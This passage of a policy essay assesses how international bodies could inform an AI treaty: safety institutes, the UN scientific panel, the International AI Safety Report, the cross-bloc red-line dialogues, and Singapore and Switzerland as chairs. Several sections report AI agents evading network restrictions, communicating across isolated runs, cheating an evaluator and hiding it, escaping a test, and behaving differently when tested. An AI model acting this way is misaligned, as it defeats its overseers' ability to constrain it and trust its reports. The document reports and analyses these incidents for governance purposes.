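Most of the network's members are rich countries, and Kenya is the only African member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded each institute's part in the three exercises and found that influence was concentrated in an even smaller group. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them under its own framework. The AI graders in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part to check the Telugu and Hindi grading.

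Wealth does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada has no record of running the models either. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The network could do this without changing its membership, and could also invite India's institute. It would still have far fewer members than the UN, so a wider body of states would need to adopt the annex that the institutes draft.

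Critics can also object that companies or the White House can withhold unreleased models from the institutes, as AISI found in September. The joint exercises relied largely on open models, which anyone can download, so they show that the institutes can develop a method together but not that they could examine an unreleased model together.

Developing the method may be enough for an annex, though. The institutes could write the tests and try them out on open models, and each government could then require developers under its jurisdiction to submit their models for testing. One member, the European Commission, can already demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. Its AI Office has practised on the network's hacking tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

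A change of government can quickly redirect an institute, as CAISI's history shows. The exercise that CAISI missed still went ahead, and methods that an institute has already published remain available after its government changes. However, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other institutes cannot match their tests to a framework they have not seen, and American negotiators might later reject an annex because it conflicts with that framework.

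### A separate channel to Chinese institutes

China would have good reason to reject an annex drafted by this network. Most of the members are American allies, and CAISI has been openly competitive. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. Even if the measurements are right, a Chinese official would not want the same office to write a treaty's test.

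Admitting China to the network might lead the United States to leave, so a separate channel looks more practical. China has a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and laboratories set up in early 2025. Its members and a few of the network's institutes could run joint trials on open models, as the UK could do with its own annex. Singapore and the UK, which have led the joint exercises, already have the annotation guides and software.

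Scientists from rival blocs have done this kind of work before. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva and agreed on a system for detecting nuclear tests, with about 170 monitoring stations on land. Talks on a test ban opened that October, largely because of their report. In January 1959 the United States presented new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought, and the Soviet Union suspected a manoeuvre. A joint list of AI tests would face the same problem much sooner, because new models appear every few months. The two sides should therefore agree on a procedure for revising the list before negotiating its contents.

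## International scientific panels and the text of an agreement

The safety institutes test models themselves, while a scientific panel reviews other people's tests and other published research, then reports what researchers know, where they disagree and how strong the evidence is. Governments can consult two such assessments of AI, one from the UN panel that Yoshua Bengio co-chairs and one from an international team that he chairs. A third group, made up of Chinese and Western scientists, does not represent any government and has gone further than either by proposing limits.

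### Where assessment ends

On the 72-hour reporting clause, a panel would be assessing evidence if it reported that a definition based on deaths would have missed the Hugging Face breach, but prescribing policy if it told states to adopt a broader definition. Many useful findings are conditional. In 2018, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Governments had asked about the 1.5°C limit, so the panel was telling them what their own aim required.

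A finding has authority when people who want different things can all accept it. For instance, American and Chinese officials could agree that an AI agent escaped from a test while disagreeing about who should be told. If the panel also recommended reporting such escapes to the UN, an official who disliked the idea would have a reason to attack the evidence and could accuse the panel of choosing facts to support its recommendation. States could ignore the recommendation anyway, and the panel might lose readers for the rest of its work.

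### How the UN chose its panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. It asks 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and any thematic briefs they think necessary. The panel synthesises existing research and runs no tests. Because its mandate excludes military AI, it could not advise negotiators on hacking by armed forces.

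The Secretary-General picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. No country or employer could have more than two members. Two are American, two are Chinese, and eight come from African countries, whereas the institutes' network has one African member. The resolution also required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

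The Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and the US government also complained that the selection was not transparent. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

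The vote gives the panel wider support than the Russian resolution won in November. It also shows that writing with restraint may do little to protect a panel from objections. The United States objected before the panel had first met, so nothing its members wrote could have caused the objection.

Other critics doubt the panel's independence. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran itself. Richer countries opposed giving governments any say. The two sides settled on a vague resolution with no rules of procedure, which left the members to write their own. The British delegate urged the members to publish their rules after writing them.

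The panel's funding raises similar questions. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) list the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and complain that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Publishing the declarations would be easy, and the panel should do it before negotiators need to rely on its findings.

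### What the panel has written

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before presenting it to the UN's Global Dialogue. The report found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also found that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Regulators and companies already use more than 40 types of governance instrument, but rarely measure whether these work. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

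Two of the panel's findings would help a drafter. The panel said that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, because testing the model alone can miss the danger. It also said that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Inspectors would therefore have no way to check compliance with a treaty that required only "meaningful human oversight".

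The co-chairs said they had deliberately left out policy recommendations, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The text mostly avoids them, though it calls structured dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical" and a UN platform "one promising option" for hosting it. A US official who considers the panel an overreach could fairly call that a recommendation. Guterres went much further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

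On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to the brief, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. It declined to estimate how likely a severe case is, and it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

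The definition is a good starting point for a treaty, though a drafter would still have to decide what "reliably" means. The brief also argues for sharing reports across borders, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

The presentation was less restrained. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), one member says "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then described the panel as calling for stronger safeguards, in a story that Global Issues carried as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Two days later, Bengio appeared before the Security Council as the panel's co-chair and asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua.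 He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on such designs. Bengio was entitled to say this, but governments will not always separate the co-chair's views from the panel's findings.

A panel can also favour a policy without recommending one, through its choice of what to explain. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief treated the breach mainly as a fault in the model when it was a company's failure of secure design and oversight. The paper also objects to language that credits agents with motives. The brief does discuss liability, though it stresses the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. It also describes words such as "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour that follows from corporate choices.

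The disagreement affects what a treaty should say. If the fault lay in how OpenAI trained its agents, the treaty needs a clause on training and testing. If OpenAI neglected ordinary security, a clause making developers pay for damage might be enough. The facts in the brief support both clauses, so a drafter should use its account of events without treating it as an argument for one over the other.

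### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The UK pays for it, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Bengio recruits the writers, who numbered more than 100 for the second full edition in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say. The report makes no policy recommendations.

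The 2026 edition concluded that AI's abilities were still improving quickly but unevenly, and that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of this risk management was voluntary.

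China, the EU and the UK were among the backers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to support the final version, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. Backing the report commits a government to very little, since no state has to accept any particular finding. The American refusal therefore reflects the Trump administration's attitude to international AI safety work more than it reflects the evidence.

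Negotiators who consult both assessments should not count them as two independent opinions. They share a leader, and the UN panel cites the safety report for one of its central ideas, that governments must either act on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. The safety report's methods have had longer to develop, while the UN panel has a mandate from the Assembly. The table compares them with the scientists' dialogues and the climate panel.

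| Body | Who picks the experts | Who approves the text | How often it publishes | Does it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | Every year, plus briefs | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair | The writers, after comments from governments' nominees | About once a year, plus updates | No |
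| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | The scientists who sign | After each meeting | Yes |
| IPCC | Bureaus that governments elect | Governments, line by line for the summary | Every six to seven years | No |

### The scientists who proposed limits

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023 and bring together senior scientists from China and the West. They have no official mandate, so their members are free to recommend whatever they choose. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or persistently mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. The signatories included Bengio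 and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists.

The list shows that scientists from both countries can agree on wording their governments have not. But it would need a lot of work before it could go into a treaty. The line on cyberattacks depends on "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach fell short of that. The line is also based on capability, so it would apply to a model that could attack a bank but never had. At a later meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked for verifiable lines that considered how a system tends to behave as well as what it can do.

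No government has adopted the five lines. The closest result came in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting, when 16 companies promised to say what risks they would consider intolerable. Each company could set its own threshold, so the promise lacked the common limits the scientists wanted. At the UN in September 2025, Ressa announced a separate appeal for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no state has a mandate to negotiate red lines.

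The appeal also creates a difficulty for the UN panel, because both of its co-chairs had publicly supported limits on AI before the Assembly appointed them. This is one more reason to keep the panel out of the drafting, although it does not make their evidence wrong, and scientists who had never expressed a view on AI risk would probably know less about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a gathering in Singapore, avoids the problem by ranking research topics instead of limits.

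### What the climate panel did in 1990

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and it finished its first report in August 1990. That December, the General Assembly set up a separate committee to negotiate a climate convention. The committee began work in February 1991 and adopted the text 15 months later. Many developing countries had insisted on negotiating under the Assembly because they had sent few experts to the IPCC and thought industrialised countries dominated it.

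The separation between scientific assessment and treaty drafting was less strict than it now looks. One of the IPCC's three working groups, under an American chair, dealt with policy and drew up a list of possible elements for a climate convention. The negotiators could use the list but still had to agree on their own text. They went ahead even though the IPCC had said in its 1990 report that scientists were unlikely to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

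The IPCC's scientists calculated that stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would take immediate emission cuts of more than 60%, but the climate convention gave rich countries only a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. Because a different body negotiated the convention, nobody had to lower the 60% figure to get a deal, and later negotiators could still use it to show how far the convention fell short.

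Governments bargain over the IPCC's summaries, which they approve line by line. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, because the charts bore on which countries should cut emissions. The charts stayed in the full report. Approval also helps, because a government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dispute it in treaty talks. The UN's AI panel avoids this interference but lacks the benefit. Its preliminary report does not commit even the panel's own members to every point, and any state can disown it.

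Negotiators on AI could get part of the benefit by approving a few factual statements when talks open, such as an account of the Hugging Face breach, without needing a veto over the rest of the panel's work.

### Whether AI can wait for an assessment cycle

An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold between two annual reports and more than a thousandfold in six years. A threshold based on an IPCC-style report would be obsolete by the time the report appeared.

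The IPCC's first report took less than two years, and its long cycle came later. The UN panel is faster still, and published its September brief about two months after the breach. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out, and the panel released this one unedited. Because the panel cannot demand records, it relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. A brief can therefore alert negotiators to a gap in a definition, but they should want firmer evidence before fixing a number in a treaty.

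The panel would be poorly suited to drafting the agreement. It has broad legitimacy and includes members from both the United States and China, but its members do not speak for their governments, and most have never written a treaty clause. A separate committee should draft the text, as in 1991, while the institutes write the tests. The panel could answer the committee's questions, such as how many known incidents each of three definitions for the reporting clause would have covered, and how soon the developers had noticed them. According to the preliminary report, the panel is ready for new tasks from member states, so the committee would not have to wait for a change of mandate.

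Some diplomats may want these bodies to have more power. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Oweke says a review in 2027 or 2028 could give the panel and the Global Dialogue "more teeth" to work on norms. The Dialogue could use that power, but if the panel worked on norms, states would have a reason to doubt its evidence.

The ozone treaty offers a better way to give scientists influence. Its members must review its controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments, but they decide what to change. An AI treaty could require its members to review the incident definitions within three months of any panel brief that identified a gap. Governments would then have to consider the panel's findings, even though the panel would never have to recommend anything.

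## Singapore as a go-between for Washington and Beijing

A committee drafting an AI treaty would need a chair whom Washington and Beijing both accept. The chair could come from a country with no ties to either. Bhutan comes close, since it has formal diplomatic relations with neither. Nobody could accuse it of working for one of them, but it has no embassy in either capital through which to learn what each government might sign.

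Singapore has working ties to both Washington and Beijing. It lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, and China is its largest trading partner. In 2015 it hosted the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan since 1949, and in 2018 it hosted Donald Trump's meeting with North Korea's Kim Jong Un. Singapore hears more from the two governments than Bhutan would, but each may wonder what it tells the other, and each can punish it. Its candidacy depends on whether governments trust a go-between that has its own interests.

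### Why a leaning can make a mediator believable

Suppose Singapore warned Chinese officials that the United States would leave the talks unless China dropped a clause. The officials would want to know whether this was true or whether Singapore was just trying to get a deal. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models this problem as "cheap talk", in which a mediator can send a false message as easily as a true one. Each side knows its own limits but is unsure of its opponent's. If a side believes the mediator's warning, it gives way, and an agreement becomes more likely. A mediator who cares only about reaching agreement would therefore send the warning whether or not it was true, so the listener ignores it. A mediator who favours the opponent has the same problem. The listener can trust only a mediator who shares its preferences, because that mediator would have said so if the opponent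 were bluffing.

Kydd gives two examples. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and President Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate the threat. The examples illustrate the model but hardly prove it. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

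Singapore has a strong reason to want an agreement of almost any kind, because a conflict between its two main partners would hurt it badly. That counts against it in the model, but Kydd notes a possible exception for a mediator who agrees with one side on one issue and with the other side on another, and Singapore is closer to this case. Like China, it wants the UN to have a role in AI governance. If it told Beijing that Washington would never accept a UN inspectorate, Beijing could believe it, because Singapore would be passing on news it disliked. If it told Washington that China would insist on such a body, American officials might suspect it of pressing its own wish. They would be more likely to believe Singapore on military AI, since it wants American forces to stay in Asia and would not lightly suggest limits on them.

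Besides passing on warnings, mediators make proposals and manage the agenda, as Kydd points out, and a penholder spends more time on these two tasks. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) examines a different task, persuading two sides that they can safely cooperate. To do this in a single round of talks, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position and not stand to lose too much from conflict. A mediator biased towards one side is ineffective. Singapore probably meets the first two conditions but stands to lose too much from conflict to meet the third.

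Reputation may make up for some of this, because Singapore expects to deal with both governments for decades and would lose a great deal if either caught it lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democracies are more credible mediators partly because their media are more likely to expose a deception. That helps Singapore less, since its government tightly regulates the press.

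### What rivals agreed on in Singapore

On 26 April 2025 Singapore gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss which AI safety research should come first. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended, as did researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result. A planning committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, prepared a consultation draft from existing research agendas, sent it to all participants and revised it over several rounds.

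A treaty chair works in much the same way, but this group had an easier task. Its members spoke for themselves, left policy out and could settle a disagreement by listing both research topics. They defined terms such as "control" and "verification" only for their own document. The list of participants includes no US federal official.

The document's most useful idea for a go-between is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would gain from sharing. Song and colleagues compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. Their examples include methods of evaluating risks, standards for managing them, some ways of verifying claims, and the thresholds at which a risk calls for action. Thresholds fit the aviation comparison least well. Two governments can fund research on where a threshold should lie and still disagree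 over a treaty that uses it, because one country's developers may have to stop before the other's.

The second meeting, in May 2026, came closer to what a treaty would need. Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance joined the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, along with a research academy under China's industry ministry. The contributors came from 13 countries, though again none is listed under a US federal agency. Singapore's digital regulator ran the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute. Staff from rival countries wrote a long technical text together, which is good practice for drafting a treaty annex.

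A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (ensuring people can stop an agent while it is running). For each principle, the report describes existing governance in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, so a drafter could use it to find duties that all four already recognise. The contributors also made shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents a priority, about three months before Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an incident-reporting pilot. But they described their work as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

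### Singapore's officials and the small states

Singapore's AI safety institute has led much of the international network's joint testing, so its staff know how a badly worded test can mislead. In January, the government also published a framework for governing AI agents, which the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the world. But the framework is non-binding, so writing it gave officials little practice in deciding what counts as a violation.

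The institute is small. It grew out of a university research centre that opened in 2022 with S$50 million, less than a third of the UK institute's initial funding. It could check an adviser's wording about AI agents or translated tests, but would need help from larger institutes on biological weapons or training runs.

At the UN, Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). That is more than half the General Assembly, but the members do not vote as a bloc and have not asked Singapore to speak for them on AI. The forum is more useful for consultation. Singapore could send the members a draft before the main choices are fixed and publish their comments, which would answer some of the complaints that small countries see texts too late. It did something similar in 2024, when it and Rwanda published an AI playbook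 based on small states' experience.

Singapore does not appear to have hosted any official US–China talks on AI. The 2024 round took place in Geneva, and a photograph published with Lim and Kok's article shows that the two sides met in September 2026 at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Experts from the two countries also meet privately. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

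A go-between might have helped at the Geneva round. Singer (2026), in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A trusted third country could have asked both governments beforehand whom they were sending and what they hoped to discuss. In September, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How named evaluation, incident reporting and communication as subjects on which countries with different rules could agree (Lee 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The two sides could have discussed all three in Geneva without raising the subject of chips.

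### Three chairs and their texts

The best evidence that Singapore could draft an AI agreement comes from its diplomats' work on UN texts about other subjects. Tommy Koh's work on the law of the sea is the closest precedent for a technical treaty. In the late 1970s he chaired a group that had to decide what companies would pay to mine the deep seabed. Developing countries wanted high charges, industrialised countries said these would kill the industry, and nobody had reliable figures because nobody had mined the seabed commercially. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of a mining project. Koh encouraged delegates to question the researchers and see how different charges would affect a project's profits. He then wrote a compromise that let a company choose between a charge on its production and a lower charge plus a share of its profits.

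The model was American, but delegates from poor countries came to rely on it, partly because its results also contradicted some American arguments. An AI chair could similarly use test results from the safety institutes to show delegations which existing AI models each proposed threshold would cover.

Koh became president of the whole conference in 1981, just as the new Reagan administration reopened questions that earlier American negotiators had treated as nearly settled. The final text included concessions to Washington, such as a guaranteed council seat for the largest consumer of seabed minerals. Despite these concessions and Koh's skill as chair, the United States called for a vote in April 1982 and lost by 130 to four, with China in the majority. Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, largely to meet American objections, but the United States has still not joined the treaty.

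Rena Lee presided over the talks on protecting marine life in the high seas from 2018. At the states' request, she turned their proposals into a first draft treaty in 2019, with competing options where they disagreed, and narrowed them in later drafts. In March 2023, after a final stretch of more than 36 hours, she announced a deal. She let lawyers tidy the wording but refused to reopen the substance, which stopped governments from using the wait before adoption to win back what they had conceded. The United States and China both signed on the first day. Baharudin (2025), in *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*, reported that the treaty had reached the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force in January 2026.

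Burhan Gafoor chaired the UN working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025. The group was separate from the cybercrime talks and did not write a treaty. It worked by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each veto any report. Gafoor issued a series of drafts, reusing language that states had accepted in earlier reports and leaving out proposals they still disputed, such as a separate group on international law. In July 2025 all the states, including the United States under the Trump administration, accepted a final report that set up a permanent forum. The group had also created a directory of officials for governments to contact during a cyber incident, and more than 100 states had joined it.

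Gafoor's record is the most relevant to an AI text now, because he won agreement from Washington and Beijing under a US president hostile to global governance. The compromise was that the report imposed no new binding duties. An AI incident channel could copy his directory almost unchanged, but governments would still have to decide which incidents to report.

The three chairs had UN mandates and years to work. Other states also chose them as individuals, so their records show that Singapore produces good chairs, but the next one may not be as good. Singapore also sometimes had its own interests in the outcome. As a port beside a busy strait, it cared a great deal about shipping rights in the law of the sea, and Koh succeeded without hiding this.

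### What the two powers could withhold

Singapore has no frontier developer to protect, but its companies and agencies rely heavily on American chips and cloud services. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains how quickly such access can end. In June 2026 a US directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because the company could not check nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone until the controls were lifted. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on Google's Gemma and then on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen. Using models from both countries spreads the risk, although the Chinese ones still need chips to run on.

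The dispute over chips is harder for Singapore to avoid. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025, but less than 2% were shipped there. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final users of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. If Singapore prosecutes such cases vigorously, China may conclude that it is enforcing American policy, and if it does not, the United States may treat the country as a gap in its export controls. Neither government would want Singapore to write a clause on computing power.

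Singapore was also an early signatory of Pax Silica, the American-led chip supply alliance. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording is broad enough to cover a new AI institution unconnected to China. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. For now, the United States and China both have reasons to keep Singapore friendly, since they are competing for AI partnerships in Southeast Asia, as CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports.

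### Whether Wong's endorsement hurts

In September 2026, Wong joined other leaders in backing the call for control of frontier models, but neither Trump nor Xi did. The next day he wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). That statement would offend neither power. But the leaders also asked UN members to explore a new international institution, and the White House opposes new AI oversight bodies.

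Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, interpreted Singapore's endorsement of the leaders' call moderately when he spoke at the General Assembly five days later. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he said it was too late to halt AI development and asked countries to explore options including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The headline overstates the speech, because the convention was only one of the options he raised. Garekar also wrote that the leaders called for binding international oversight, but in the President of Finland's text, they ask only that states explore a new institution. American officials who relied on the press coverage might think Singapore had asked for more than it had.

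The endorsement probably does little harm in Beijing, because China also wants AI governance to run through the UN. Balakrishnan has also explained China's position to Americans, telling an audience in New York that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result and had no intention of missing the next one. Chinese officials might still object if a new institution sent foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

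The endorsement slightly weakens Singapore's credibility in Washington. On Kydd's 2006 account it could help, because it shows that Singapore cares about the issue and holds a position between a halt and no rules at all. But on 12 October Wong went further and called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten requirements over time (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). That is much closer to the global regulation Trump rejects than anything in the September text. If Singapore now told American officials that China would accept nothing less than outside audits, they would have good reason to doubt the claim.

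The liability is much smaller for incident reporting. Wong proposed his voluntary pilot on 28 October, after Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a warning channel, and the pilot needs no watchdog. Singapore could draft the incident categories, ask American and Chinese testers to try them on public cases such as the Hugging Face breach, and leave its audit proposal out of the text.

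## Switzerland and other small states as hosts and chairs

Singapore's prime minister called for a global watchdog, which made Singapore harder for Washington to accept as a go-between. Switzerland, which is due to host the next major AI summit in June 2027, has proposed no new institution that the United States or China could reject. At the New Delhi summit in February, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised that his country would "only be the facilitators" (Schneider 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Switzerland cannot put much military or commercial pressure on either country, so its candidacy depends on neutrality, a term people use in several senses.

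### What Swiss neutrality covers

Under the law of neutrality, set out in the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state stays out of wars between other states, keeps their troops off its territory and applies any restrictions on arms exports equally to both sides. The law does not cover trade, human rights or AI, so Switzerland could obey it fully and still support every clause of an American draft.

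An impartial chair gives each delegation a fair hearing, reports objections accurately and does not push their own government's wishes. This depends on how the individual behaves, so a diplomat from a NATO country can do it, and coming from a neutral country does not guarantee it.

Geneva would be a useful venue for AI talks even if nobody thought Switzerland was neutral. About 180 states keep permanent missions there, and the city houses the UN's European headquarters, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Trade Organization. A small delegation could attend years of talks without flying in for each session, and could get help from colleagues who already negotiate technical standards. The United States and China held their 2024 AI talks in Geneva, and Scott Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated over tariffs there in May 2025, both times without asking a Swiss diplomat to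 chair.

### How a chair without power shapes a text

In *Formal leadership in multilateral negotiations*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that states give chairs control over procedure because large negotiations tend to stall without it. Too many issues compete for time, governments hide what they would accept, and nobody can speak for the group. A chair deals with these problems by managing the agenda, brokering compromises and representing the negotiators to outsiders. This role gives the chair private information and procedural control that no delegation has.

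Suppose one government would accept any reporting deadline of two days or more but publicly demands ten. Another would accept anything up to five days but publicly demands one. Their public positions do not overlap, so the talks appear to have failed. If both have told the chair the truth in confidence, the chair knows that any deadline from two to five days would work. The chair can save the clause by proposing a deadline in that range, and the number chosen decides which government gains more. Tallberg therefore argues in *Formal leadership* (2009) that chairs make agreement more likely and can also steer it towards the outcome they prefer.

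Most of the evidence comes from the EU, where member states take turns chairing meetings of ministers. Tallberg asks how far it applies elsewhere, since the EU is an unusual organisation. Its members also have to keep dealing with each other, whereas the United States could leave AI talks. Blavoukos and Bourantonis found that a chair can strongly affect the outcome, but only with enough political support, a suitable mandate and a suitable voting rule. Even a skilled Swiss chair would therefore need some support from the United States.

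A chair from a country without a frontier developer may still have something to gain from the treaty. Switzerland benefits from hosting international organisations and would probably like an AI treaty's secretariat to be in Geneva, so a Swiss chair should let somebody else draft the article on the secretariat's location.

### Schneider's record as a chair

From 2022 to 2024, Schneider chaired the committee that wrote the Council of Europe's AI convention. He and the secretariat prepared working drafts, and he saw the text through to adoption even though the United States had threatened not to sign. The compromise on private companies is a good example of brokerage because it was flexible enough for both the United States and the European Union to accept.

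Schneider counts this flexibility as a strength, because countries with different legal traditions can join without having identical rules. This is reasonable for general principles but would work badly for incident reporting. If every country chose its own definition of an incident, a government that received no warning could not tell whether nothing had happened or the other country did not count what happened as an incident.

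He describes the participants as 55 countries "from all over the world", but China was not among them. His record shows that he can settle disputes between the United States and its friends, which is easier than settling one between the United States and China. Switzerland has signed the convention but had not ratified it by late October 2026.

Schneider also doubts that any single instrument can govern AI. He compares AI to engines, which countries regulate through thousands of norms for vehicles, machines and the people who use them. But the comparison also gives some support to a narrow treaty. Schneider notes that countries have harmonised their rules for aeroplanes more than those for cars, which people mostly use locally, and a frontier model that can attack a foreign computer system is more like an aeroplane than a car.

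### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The summit will take place at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress, and to encourage trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The office says the plan leaves room for new developments, so the organisers could still add a session on escaped agents or incident reports.

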